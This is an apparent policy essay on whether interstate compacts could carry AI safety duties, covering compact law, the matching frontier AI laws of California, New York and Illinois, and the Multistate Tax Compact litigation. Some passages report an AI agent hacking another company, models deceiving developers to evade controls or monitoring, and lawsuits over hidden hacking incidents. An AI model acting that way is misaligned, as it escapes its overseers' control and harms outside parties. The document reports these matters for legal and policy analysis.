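# Could interstate compacts carry binding safety obligations for AI developers?

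## How an interstate compact works

An interstate compact is an agreement that two or more US states enact as law and that binds them to one another as a contract. Compacts are older than the Constitution, and until about 1920 most of them settled boundary disputes. In 1921 New York and New Jersey used one for a new purpose, creating a joint agency with its own governing body, today's Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, to develop their shared harbour. States have since written compacts about river water, parole, fisheries, insurance policies and radioactive waste. Some compacts regulate private businesses. Every Vote Equal's *Interstate Compacts*, a book chapter by campaigners for a compact on presidential elections, describes one that governs the privately owned buses and vans that carry paying passengers around Washington, D.C.

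States might also use a compact to impose duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. State laws define these developers by computing power and, for the heavier duties, by revenue. How much states could require through a compact depends a good deal on the duty.

Three duties are at issue. Model evaluation means that the developer or an outside body tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Incident reporting means telling a regulator about a critical safety incident, an event involving a frontier model that state law requires the developer to report. Licensing means that a model or a developer may not operate without a regulator's prior approval. These duties place very different demands on the regulator. To receive incident reports, a state needs an office and a penalty for failing to report. To oversee evaluations, it needs a standard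 for adequate testing and people able to judge the results. To issue licences, it needs a body with the legal power to refuse approval before a model is released.

The most reliable count of interstate compacts is probably the "more than 275" in *Interstate Compacts* (2025), a slide deck from the Council of State Governments, because the Council keeps the national database. The Council is a nonpartisan organisation that helps states draft compacts, and its deck also counts 2,200 separate enactments by state legislatures, or about 43 per state. Other sources give lower figures. ICAOS's *Nature of Interstate Compacts* (2026), part of a legal handbook from the commission that oversees offenders on parole or probation outside the state that sentenced them, gives more than 260. The Council's western office, CSG West (2026), still gives "more than 200", the same figure that GAO's *Interstate Compacts*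 (2007), a report by the audit office of Congress, took from the Council almost two decades ago.

### From draft to law

Governors once appointed commissioners who negotiated a compact and then took it back to their legislatures. Now an organisation outside the legislatures often drafts the text. In the Council of State Governments' process, an advisory group of about 20 state officials, stakeholders and experts recommends what the compact should contain. A drafting team of five to eight people turns the recommendations into a text, circulates it for comment, revises it and releases it to the states. Industry groups have also sponsored compacts, on insurance products and on oil and gas. According to Every Vote Equal, they did so partly to discourage Congress from regulating.

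A legislature can also skip this process and pass a compact it wrote itself. Its statute is then what the Supreme Court once called a "continuing offer", which other states accept by passing the same text.

Each state's legislature enacts a compact as it would an ordinary bill, and the governor can veto it. Vermont's governor once vetoed a New England compact on water pollution, though the state joined later. A compact is more than a set of similar statutes because the states exchange promises. ICAOS's *Interstate Compacts are Formal Agreements Between States* (2026) describes this exchange in terms of contract law, as an offer, an acceptance, and consideration, meaning what each side gets out of the bargain, such as the end of a dispute or a joint system of regulation.

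A state that joins a compact must adopt the whole text and cannot later amend it alone, as ICAOS's *Compacts Are Not Uniform Laws* (2026) explains. A uniform law, by contrast, is a model statute that each state may adopt in part, adapt, and later amend on its own.

A compact takes effect only when enough states have joined to meet the threshold in its text, which is usually a number of states. The National Popular Vote Compact, which would commit its members' presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, uses electoral votes instead. According to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, 19 jurisdictions have enacted the compact, but it is still 48 electoral votes short and so does not yet bind them. Once a compact reaches its threshold, the member states appoint an interim board and, if the compact creates a commission, convene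 its first meeting.

Developing a compact can take a long time. In 2005, Congress authorised states to develop a compact on siting electric transmission lines, and the Council completed the text in 2012. Seven years would be too slow for a rule about how to test AI models, unless the compact left the technical detail to a commission that could revise it without going back to every legislature.

### What the consent of Congress changes

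Some compacts also need the consent of Congress. The Compact Clause, in Article I, section 10, clause 3 of the Constitution, provides that "No State shall, without the Consent of Congress ..." (quoted in full in Crocker 2023, *A Prophylactic Approach to Compact Constitutionality*). The Supreme Court requires consent only for compacts that would increase the power of the states at the expense of federal supremacy, although the clause read literally covers every compact.

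The Constitution does not specify how Congress must consent to a compact. Congress can approve a finished compact by statute or authorise a class of compacts before they are written. It can also consent implicitly. The Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Compacts* (2023) describes an 1893 case about the border between Virginia and Tennessee, in which the Court inferred consent because Congress had used the agreed boundary in later legislation. Congress may also attach conditions to its consent, such as requiring that federal courts hear any disputes.

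The U.S. Supreme Court clarified how congressional consent affects a compact's legal status in *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981). John Adams was in prison in Pennsylvania when New Jersey prosecutors asked for temporary custody to try him there. They relied on the Interstate Agreement on Detainers, a compact among 48 states, the District of Columbia and the federal government. Adams sued in federal court, arguing that Pennsylvania owed him a hearing before the transfer. While his case was on appeal, a Pennsylvania court ruled against such hearings in another prisoner's case. The justices therefore first had to decide whether the compact's meaning was a question of state law, on which a state court's reading would normally prevail.

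They held that it was a question of federal law. Two conditions had to hold. Congress must have authorised the agreement, and the subject must be one on which Congress could properly legislate itself. The authorisation was the Crime Control Consent Act of 1934, which gave states advance permission for compacts against crime 22 years before anyone drafted the detainer agreement. The subject also fell within the powers of Congress over interstate commerce and extradition. Consent therefore transformed the states' agreement into federal law, and under the justices' own reading of it Adams had been entitled to his hearing. Three justices dissented. (New Jersey had long since tried and convicted him.)

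An AI compact that Congress has consented to would very likely meet the subject-matter condition, because developers offer their models across state lines and Congress can regulate interstate commerce.

A compact's status as federal law matters in practice largely because of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A preempted state rule has no force, even if the legislature passed it properly. As the Congressional Research Service notes, a compact with congressional consent can preempt inconsistent state laws, so a member state could not undercut it with a later statute. A compact without consent is still a contract and a statute in each member state, but a federal statute can displace it like any other state law.

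GAO reports that Congress typically reserves the right to alter, amend or repeal its consent to a compact. But the general view among compact lawyers, according to ICAOS's *Withdrawal and Modification of Congressional Consent* (2026), is that consent cannot be withdrawn. Two federal appeals courts have leaned toward that view, one of them out of concern that any hint of impermanence would damage the concept of a compact. The Supreme Court has not ruled. Even if consent is permanent, the Law Library of Congress points out that Congress gives up none of its constitutional powers by consenting, so a Congress opposed to state AI rules could probably pass a law overriding the compact without revoking its consent.

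### The commission

A boundary compact needs no staff because little remains to be done once the states agree on the line. Compacts that require continuing decisions usually create a compact commission, a joint body with members from each state and whatever powers the compact gives it. Every Vote Equal reports, based on a 2003 directory, that about half of compacts have a commission.

Counts of commissions that can regulate are also old, and narrower. GAO reviewed 59 environmental and natural resource compacts with congressional approval and found that 46 had created commissions. It surveyed 45 of these and heard back from 36. Just over 55 percent of those, or about 20, said they could issue regulations, and nearly all of the 20 thought they had enough authority to enforce them. That is a fair number of regulators for one policy area. But the commissions were describing their own powers,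 and most of the compacts concerned shared rivers, fish, forests or waste, so the survey is weak evidence about whether a commission could regulate a software company.

In the same review, commissions ranged from 2 members to 48, and states generally had equal numbers of members. Elected officials appointed most commissioners, while others served because of an office they already held, such as governor or head of a natural resources department. Eleven of the 46 compacts reserved places for local representatives, and only one required each state to appoint somebody from industry. Nearly half had a federal member, but only four explicitly gave that member a vote.

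Compacts commonly give each member state an equal vote. Each state represented at a meeting of ICAOS has one vote, while national organisations of governors, legislators, chief justices, attorneys general and crime victims send non-voting members. Under a rule like that, California, where several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, would have the same vote as Wyoming. The Law Library of Congress describes several ways drafters have departed from equal voting. A 13-member board that Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia created for a bridge over the Potomac had a quorum of seven, but it needed eight votes to approve a budget or a bond issue, and a matter wholly inside one jurisdiction needed the support of two of that jurisdiction's own members. The Atlantic fisheries commission makes recommendations on a species by a majority of the states with an interest in it.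 An AI compact could similarly give more say to states where developers train or deploy models, though someone would have to define what counts as an interest.

A compact commission with rulemaking power makes rules much as an ordinary government agency does. The adult offender compact, as enacted in Wisconsin's statutes, requires its commission to publish the text of a proposed rule with its reasons, accept written evidence and argument from the public, and base the final rule on that record. If a majority of the member states' legislatures reject a rule, it loses its force in every member state. A single legislature cannot do this, but some other compacts let each state opt out of individual rules while staying in the compact.

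This arrangement rests on delegation, a legislature's grant of rulemaking or decision-making power to another body. Delegating to a compact commission seems more drastic than delegating to a state agency, because other states partly control the commission. The Ohio River compact let a commission order compliance with limits on sewage disposal, and a West Virginia court held that the state had unlawfully given outsiders part of its police power, the general power to protect health and safety. The Supreme Court reversed in *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims* (1951). According to the Congressional Research Service, it held that states may delegate this power to a compact commission because the framers meant the Compact Clause to leave room for inventive solutions to interstate problems. An AI commission would rest on the same precedent, since safety rules for a dangerous product are a classic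 use of the police power.

Funding also limits what a commission can do. Many commissions depend on annual contributions from their members, either a fixed assessment or whatever each legislature appropriates. The Law Library of Congress lists other sources that compacts have used, including fees, donations, borrowing and taxes, and the Port Authority funds itself largely from the facilities it operates. A third of the commissions that responded to GAO had no administrative staff, and the rest had between 1 and 85 full-time posts. A commission with 85 staff might run its own model evaluations, while one with only one or two could collect incident reports but might struggle to review them.

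### Which courts hear disputes

Member states can take disputes directly to the US Supreme Court because Article III of the Constitution gives it original jurisdiction over suits between states. The Court interprets compacts largely as contracts and borrows remedies from contract law. In 2023, it used this jurisdiction to rule that New Jersey could withdraw from a compact with New York that had no terms on withdrawal.

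A company has no such route. If Congress has consented to the compact, a company's claim under it raises a question of federal law, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a federal court may hear it. Without consent, disputes over the compact's meaning are ordinarily a matter of state law and may well start in state court. Courts in different states could then interpret the same sentence differently, which would weaken the uniformity that is a compact's main attraction.

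Some compacts specify in advance which courts can hear challenges to their rules. The juvenile offender compact lets any interested person petition a federal district court within sixty days of a new rule, either in Washington, D.C., or where the commission has its main office. The Interstate Commission for Juveniles' *Article VI* requires the court to set the rule aside if substantial evidence in the rulemaking record does not support it. AI developers can afford good lawyers, so a commission with a similar clause would need a solid technical record to support any evaluation standard it adopted.

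States have ways to avoid court as well, but only 12 of the 46 commission compacts that GAO examined provided for one, usually arbitration.

### Two meanings of "binding"

People who call a compact binding may mean that it creates obligations between member states or that companies must obey it. A compact can be binding in one sense but not the other.

The Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, and the Supreme Court has applied this ban to compacts since the 1820s. A compact therefore overrides a member state's statutes, whether they were passed before or after it joined. The Interstate Commission for Juveniles' *Compacts Are Not Uniform Laws Because of Their Contractual Nature* calls compacts probably the only exception to the rule that one legislature cannot irrevocably bind the next. In 1915, for example, Washington and Oregon agreed that neither would change its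 fishing laws for their shared waters of the Columbia River without the other's approval, so each gave up the power to legislate alone on fishing there. A compact binds a member state until the compact ends or the state withdraws, and it does not bind states that never joined.

Forming an interstate compact does not by itself oblige a private company to do anything, because a company has a duty only if some law addresses it. All 50 states belong to the adult offender compact, whose commission oversees more than 100,000 cases a year, but its obligations fall on the states that send and receive offenders. The Gulf States Marine Fisheries Commission can only make recommendations to its members. Because a compact is also a statute in every member state, its drafters can write duties for companies into the text, or they can empower a commission to make rules and issue orders that apply to private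 parties, as the states on the Ohio River did.

Suppose ten states agreed by compact to make frontier developers report critical safety incidents within a fixed time, but only nine passed the necessary laws. A developer that hid an incident would break the laws of those nine states. It would have no obligation under the compact in the tenth, and the other states' remedy would be to sue that state. This gap might be tolerable for incident reporting, since regulators learn as much from nine reports of the same event as from ten. The same is true of evaluations if the states accept one another's tests. A joint licence is harder to create through promises between states, because a commission that cannot issue orders to a developer cannot keep an unapproved model off the market.

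## California, New York and Illinois: matching AI safety laws without a compact

Three states have passed nearly identical laws that already impose many of the duties an AI compact would have to carry. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first law of its kind in the country and a milder version of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The legislature then repealed and replaced the text, and the new version became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence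 Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

All three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning, and whoever trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

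The three statutes are California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They differ mainly in deadlines, offices and dates.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
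|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
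| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, plus the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
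| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Filing needed to operate | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

### A safety plan that the company writes

Each law's central duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) from theft. None of the laws sets a level of safety that the framework must reach. The state's leverage comes from penalizing companies that break their own frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting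 point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that a company can lower its risk of a penalty by promising very little in its framework.

The framework also covers model evaluation for "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. By the day it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of these risks, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which may be none.

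Incident reporting is the duty that a compact could most easily take over as it stands, though the trigger is narrow. The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and the loss causes death or bodily injury;
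- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt, so a hack like that is probably reportable only if it fits the fourth description, and a company's lawyers could argue about the phrase "materially increased". All three states use this wording, so any gap it leaves exists in all three laws.

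The penalties have a second gap. All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it. The fines are modest even for large developers. The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which a company counts as large.

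New York has begun to build up its enforcement staff. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit in November, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and supply technical expertise to other investigations. The office that receives incident reports is in a different department, so two state bodies will share responsibility for the Act.

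### Illinois's audit, and the missing licence

Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with the framework and transparency rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor's report describes any material departures from the rules and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

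CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, counts this audit as a mandatory third-party evaluation. That seems too generous, because the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the statute and its own framework. Nobody outside the company has to test the model unless the developer promised outside testing in its framework, and a developer with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

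None of the three laws requires a licence, although the wording in New York and Illinois comes close. Both states bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, significant owners and contact people. The statutes don't give the office power to turn a developer away because its model is dangerous, and they set no waiting period before release. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. To turn this into licensing, a legislature would have to add standards for approval and a power to refuse.

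The same sections also contain a funding model that compact drafters could use. Large developers in New York and Illinois must pay a proportional share of the cost of running the programme. Unlike many commissions, a compact commission funded this way would not depend on yearly appropriations from its members.

### How the texts came to match

Legislators copied from one another and dropped the provisions that met the most resistance. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this requirement. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but after fierce opposition the final version did not. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

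New York's 2026 rewrite followed California's law so closely that even the opening findings match. Both legislatures declared that their own state was leading the world in AI through companies large and small and its remarkable universities, and both listed wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits. In Illinois, the Senate used a floor amendment to replace the entire text of a bill that had been pending since January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

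Developers encouraged states to copy one another's laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this approach "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says that a national law would be best, but that without one the states can create a de facto national standard "by passing laws that mirror one another". He wants every state to require a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He says that going further risks "policy creep" and a patchwork of conflicting rules.

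Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) gives a less flattering account, in which the company turned to the states because the industry's campaign for a friendly federal law was failing. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI did accept more than some critics expected. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, told Politico that its support for Illinois's mandatory audits was a pleasant surprise. But Lehane also argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who could do them better, and the list does not include licensing. CSIS recalls that OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. So reverse federalism, as OpenAI now describes it, would spread incident reporting to more states but exclude state evaluators and state licences.

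Matching laws in three large states may be nearly as effective as a national rule for a developer that releases its models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, another law firm's briefing, concludes that California, New York and Illinois have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". That is probably right for published documents, since people in every state can read a framework that a company posts online to comply with California's law. It is less true of documents a company files confidentially with a state office.

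### Letting a federal standard stand in

Each of the three laws has an equivalence clause, which lets a developer satisfy a state duty by meeting a similar federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the process. The state office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that wants to use that federal standard files a declaration with the office. The state then treats the developer as compliant as long as it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates state law. Because guidance documents qualify, a state could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against any developer that chose to rely on it.

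The California and New York laws let a federal standard replace only the incident-reporting duty, and New York still requires developers to send it a copy of each report when they send it to the federal government. Illinois's law also lets a federal standard replace the framework and audit duties, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. Congress has not enacted any such standard, and some of the bills before it would displace the state laws altogether.

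The clauses as enacted do not cover other states' laws, so a developer that reports an incident to Illinois within 72 hours must still report it to California, even though California's deadline is much later. Each legislature could fix this by adding other states' laws to the standards that its office may designate. Three such amendments would give the states mutual recognition without a compact, although any state could repeal its own.

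### A joint statement and eight lawsuits

Legislators from the three states have also acted together. On 3 September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on every frontier laboratory to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The five signatories, two from New York, two from Illinois and one from California, want the companies to negotiate limits on the pace of development that third parties can verify independently. They say this would not replace government action, but that the technology will probably move faster than governments can. The statement is not binding, and it is odd that the lawmakers best placed to propose a joint state body instead asked the companies for an agreement among themselves.

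Attorneys general have gone further, using older laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. None of these states is among the three with a frontier safety law. The suits rest mainly on consumer protection statutes and allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it harmed children and deceived adults. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for an association of privacy professionals, notes that Arizona also accuses the company of failing to secure its testing environments and hiding the hacking incidents that followed. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and is reviewing its misaligned models, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

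The remedies matter more for a compact than the allegations do. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the states want injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would be closer to licensing than anything in the three statutes, with a judge acting as the regulator. It would apply only to OpenAI, and because the attorneys general filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases, the eight courts could reach different results.

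A settlement could bring the cases back together. Fortune cites the $18 billion deal that Meta made in August to end claims by nearly every state. The deal included new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. States also investigate jointly. In June, James subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). These methods can reach many more states than the three matching laws do, but Meta's safety measures did not bind its competitors, and a rule for frontier developers would have to bind them all.

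### What matching laws cannot do

Matching laws do not give the states a common evaluator. Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, while California is building its own scheme. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills in September, one setting criteria for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may conduct the audits covered by the new laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that this would create a California-specific regime and add to fragmentation. A developer might hire one firm that satisfies both states, but neither state has to accept the other's judgment of what counts as a competent audit.

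Staff shortages make the lack of a shared evaluator a bigger problem. In a November survey that StateScoop cites, three quarters of responding state technology officials named insufficient staffing as a major challenge in overseeing AI. The survey was about governments' own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier models. Still, states that struggle to staff their own AI programmes are unlikely to each build a team able to test the most advanced models.

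Confidential incident reports are also hard to pool. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include another state. California may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", and Illinois's list is almost the same. The last phrase most naturally means each state's own agencies, so New York could probably share reports with the other two states but might not receive any from them. A shared report could also lose some protection. New York exempts incident reports from its own public records law, but California's exemption covers reports that developers submit to California's emergency office under SB 53, and may not cover a copy forwarded from New York.

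This matters most to the 47 states other than California, New York and Illinois, which have no matching law and may hear of an incident only if somebody chooses to tell them. Those three states' offices would gain mainly from comparing their analyses, since a large developer operating nationally would have to report the same incident to all three anyway.

The third weakness is that any legislature can change the text of its law at any time, and the pressure to do so has already begun. A New York bill, in committee since May, would have the state's AI office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks (Legilist, *S 10456*, 2026). In September, Newsom told California agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and in November his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California,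 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 also directs California's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, taking into account federal and international thresholds, but it does not mention New York's or Illinois's thresholds.

Some of these changes might be improvements, and a compact would have slowed them down. Because no member may amend a compact alone, a single legislature could not weaken the common standard, nor could it adopt a stricter one unless the compact set only a minimum.

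Defenders of matching laws can reply that states have already passed them, and quickly. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026, and the governor signed it 46 days later. New York's rewrite took 78 days from introduction to signature, and California's SB 53 took less than nine months. The compact on electric transmission lines took seven years just to reach a finished text. Few states have passed matching laws so far, however. CSIS found that similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at earlier stages in mid-2026, and the two bills already differed on whether to make outside evaluation mandatory.

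Matching laws also don't need consent from Congress, because the states haven't promised each other anything, so there is no agreement for the Compact Clause to cover. This is an advantage while Congress is divided over state AI rules. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, since some compacts don't need consent either, and states have run a commission for decades without it.

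## The Multistate Tax Compact: acting without Congress

Seven states brought the Multistate Tax Compact into force in August 1967, and Congress has never approved it. The compact deals with how states tax companies that do business across state lines. Some of those companies sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the compact. An AI compact that Congress had not approved would rely mainly on that ruling.

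The states wanted to act before Congress did. In 1959, the Supreme Court held that a state could tax part of an out-of-state company's profits if it apportioned them fairly. About six months later, Congress passed a law limiting such taxes and ordered a study, which recommended a single formula for every state. Starting in 1965, members of Congress introduced bills to impose a federal scheme. Most states objected to the loss of sovereignty, and some feared losing revenue, according to the Supreme Court of California's *The Gillette Company v. Franchise Tax Board* (2015).

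State tax administrators held a special meeting in January 1966, and the states had a draft compact a year later. The compact took effect 19 months after the meeting. The threat of a federal law probably explains much of the speed.

The compact created a commission of the member states' tax administrators. The commission's powers are modest, as the U.S. Supreme Court described them in *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). It studies tax systems and recommends ways to make them more alike. It can write uniform regulations, but they take effect in a state only if that state adopts them under its own law. It can also audit a company at a state's request if the state has separately adopted the compact's article on audits. If the company withholds documents, the commission must seek a court order for them, which it can do in any state that has adopted the same article.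 A state leaves the compact by repealing it.

Between 1966 and 1973, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to approve the compact, and none reached a vote. States kept joining anyway, and the compact had 21 members by 1972. That year, U.S. Steel, General Mills, Procter & Gamble and another company sued on behalf of every business threatened with an audit by the compact's commission. They argued, among other things, that the compact was invalid without Congress's consent.

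### State power against federal power

The test for whether a compact needs Congress's consent comes from a border dispute between Virginia and Tennessee. Surveyors had drawn two rival lines, and people living between them refused to pay taxes to either state. In 1802, commissioners from both states agreed on a new line halfway between the old ones, and both legislatures ratified it the next year. More than 85 years later, Virginia asked the U.S. Supreme Court to void the agreement because Congress had never expressly consented to it.

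In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), Justice Stephen Field wrote that requiring Congress's consent for every agreement between states would make no sense. He reasoned that Massachusetts should not need an act of Congress to ship its exhibits for the Chicago World's Fair along New York's Erie Canal, and that states facing a cholera outbreak should not have to wait for Congress to meet before acting together. Field concluded that the Compact Clause covers only combinations "tending to the increase of political power in the states" that may encroach on federal supremacy.

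Virginia would have lost even without this test, because the Court also found that Congress had consented implicitly. Later courts still adopted the test. The Supreme Court first used it to decide a case in 1976, in a dispute over the boundary between New Hampshire and Maine.

Two years later the justices applied Field's test to the tax compact and upheld it by seven votes to two. The companies had argued that the test should be confined to agreements between two states that set up no independent agency. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion rejected this, finding that neither the number of members nor the existence of a commission was a problem in itself. Powell accepted that states acting together might have more bargaining power over the companies they taxed, but the question was whether they had gained power at the expense of the national government. The Congressional Research Service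 (2022) also reads the test as allowing a compact to make states more influential in general without Congress's consent.

Three features saved the compact. It gave members no new powers. Members delegated no sovereign power to the commission, since each could reject its rules. Each member could also leave at any time.

Powell answered almost every complaint the companies made by pointing out that states already had the powers in question. The companies objected to the commission's accounting methods and to supplying data on affiliated companies, but any state could use those methods in its own audits and could presumably demand the same data. The commission could not punish a company for ignoring its requests and had to go to court, just as a state's own auditor would.

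The majority also saw no problem with the member states organising against federal legislation. Powell wrote that a greater capacity to lobby Congress did not reduce what Congress could do. An AI compact formed partly to resist federal preemption would probably not need Congress's consent for that reason alone.

### White's dissent

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, thought the majority had left the Compact Clause with almost no effect. He argued that the clause would be redundant if it only stopped groups of states from doing what the Constitution already forbids each of them to do, so it must require Congress's consent for some things that a single state may do freely.

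White thought the tax compact was an obvious example. He wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to suppose that 21 states would have arrived independently at identical regulations and audits. The commission could also propose an audit that no state had requested. And because the compact took effect only after seven states had enacted it, each state knew it would not be committing itself to a tax formula alone.

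White also pointed to the commission's own reports. In the first, the commission boasted of "bottling up the Willis Bill", the federal legislation that had prompted the compact, and in a later one it opposed a tax treaty that the President had already negotiated with Britain. The compact could also hurt non-member states. If a non-member taxed all of a local company's dividend income, members might tax part of the same income, which would put pressure on the non-member to adopt the compact's approach.

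White is persuasive about how the compact worked in practice. A common formula and a joint auditor are useful because states acting separately would struggle to produce them. But his remedy was less mild than he suggested when he called the clause conciliatory for requiring only that Congress review such agreements. Congress had already let 12 bills die without a vote, so requiring its consent would probably have ended the compact without anyone in Congress voting against it.

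### A compact that did not bind its members

*U.S. Steel* established that states could have this compact without consent. It did not decide whether the compact bound them. The test that courts now use for that question comes from a banking case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors, FRS* (1985). Massachusetts and Connecticut had passed similar laws that opened their banks to buyers from other New England states, on condition that those states did the same in return. Opponents called this a compact without consent. The justices doubted that it was a compact at all, because it lacked several classic marks of one:

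- a joint body that regulates the subject;
- laws that take effect only if the other states act;
- a bar on any state changing or repealing its law alone;
- a requirement that each state reciprocate the other's regional restriction, which the Court considered the most important mark.

The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois have none of these features, and they would probably not become a compact even if the three states agreed to accept one another's incident reports. But Powell warned in *U.S. Steel* that the clause covers informal agreements as well as formal ones, so states cannot avoid it just by not calling their agreement a "compact".

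California's courts later applied these marks to the tax compact. The compact let a company apportion its income to a state using either the state's own formula or a standard one, which gave equal weight to the shares of the company's property, payroll and sales in the state. California joined in 1974. In 1993, while the state was still a member, its legislature passed a new formula that counted sales twice and applied regardless of the compact.

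The change raised taxes on companies that sold a lot in California but had few staff or buildings there. Suppose a company earned $10 million and had 5 percent of its property, 5 percent of its payroll and 20 percent of its sales in the state. California could tax 10 percent of its income, or $1 million, under the standard formula and 12.5 percent, or $1.25 million, under the new one.

Gillette and five other companies claimed that they had overpaid by about $34 million because California had denied them the choice. The state's total exposure to such claims was about $750 million, according to projectfinance.law's *Multistate companies lose California tax refund bid*. An appeals court sided with the companies in 2012, holding that California had to honour the compact's terms for as long as it remained a member. (The legislature had repealed the compact that June, while the case was pending.)

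On December 31, 2015, the Supreme Court of California unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the compact was not a binding contract, as the commission itself had argued in a brief. The court reasoned that members owed one another nothing, because a company's choice of formula benefited the company and not the other states. Members could join and leave without notice, and the commission had no authority to bind them.

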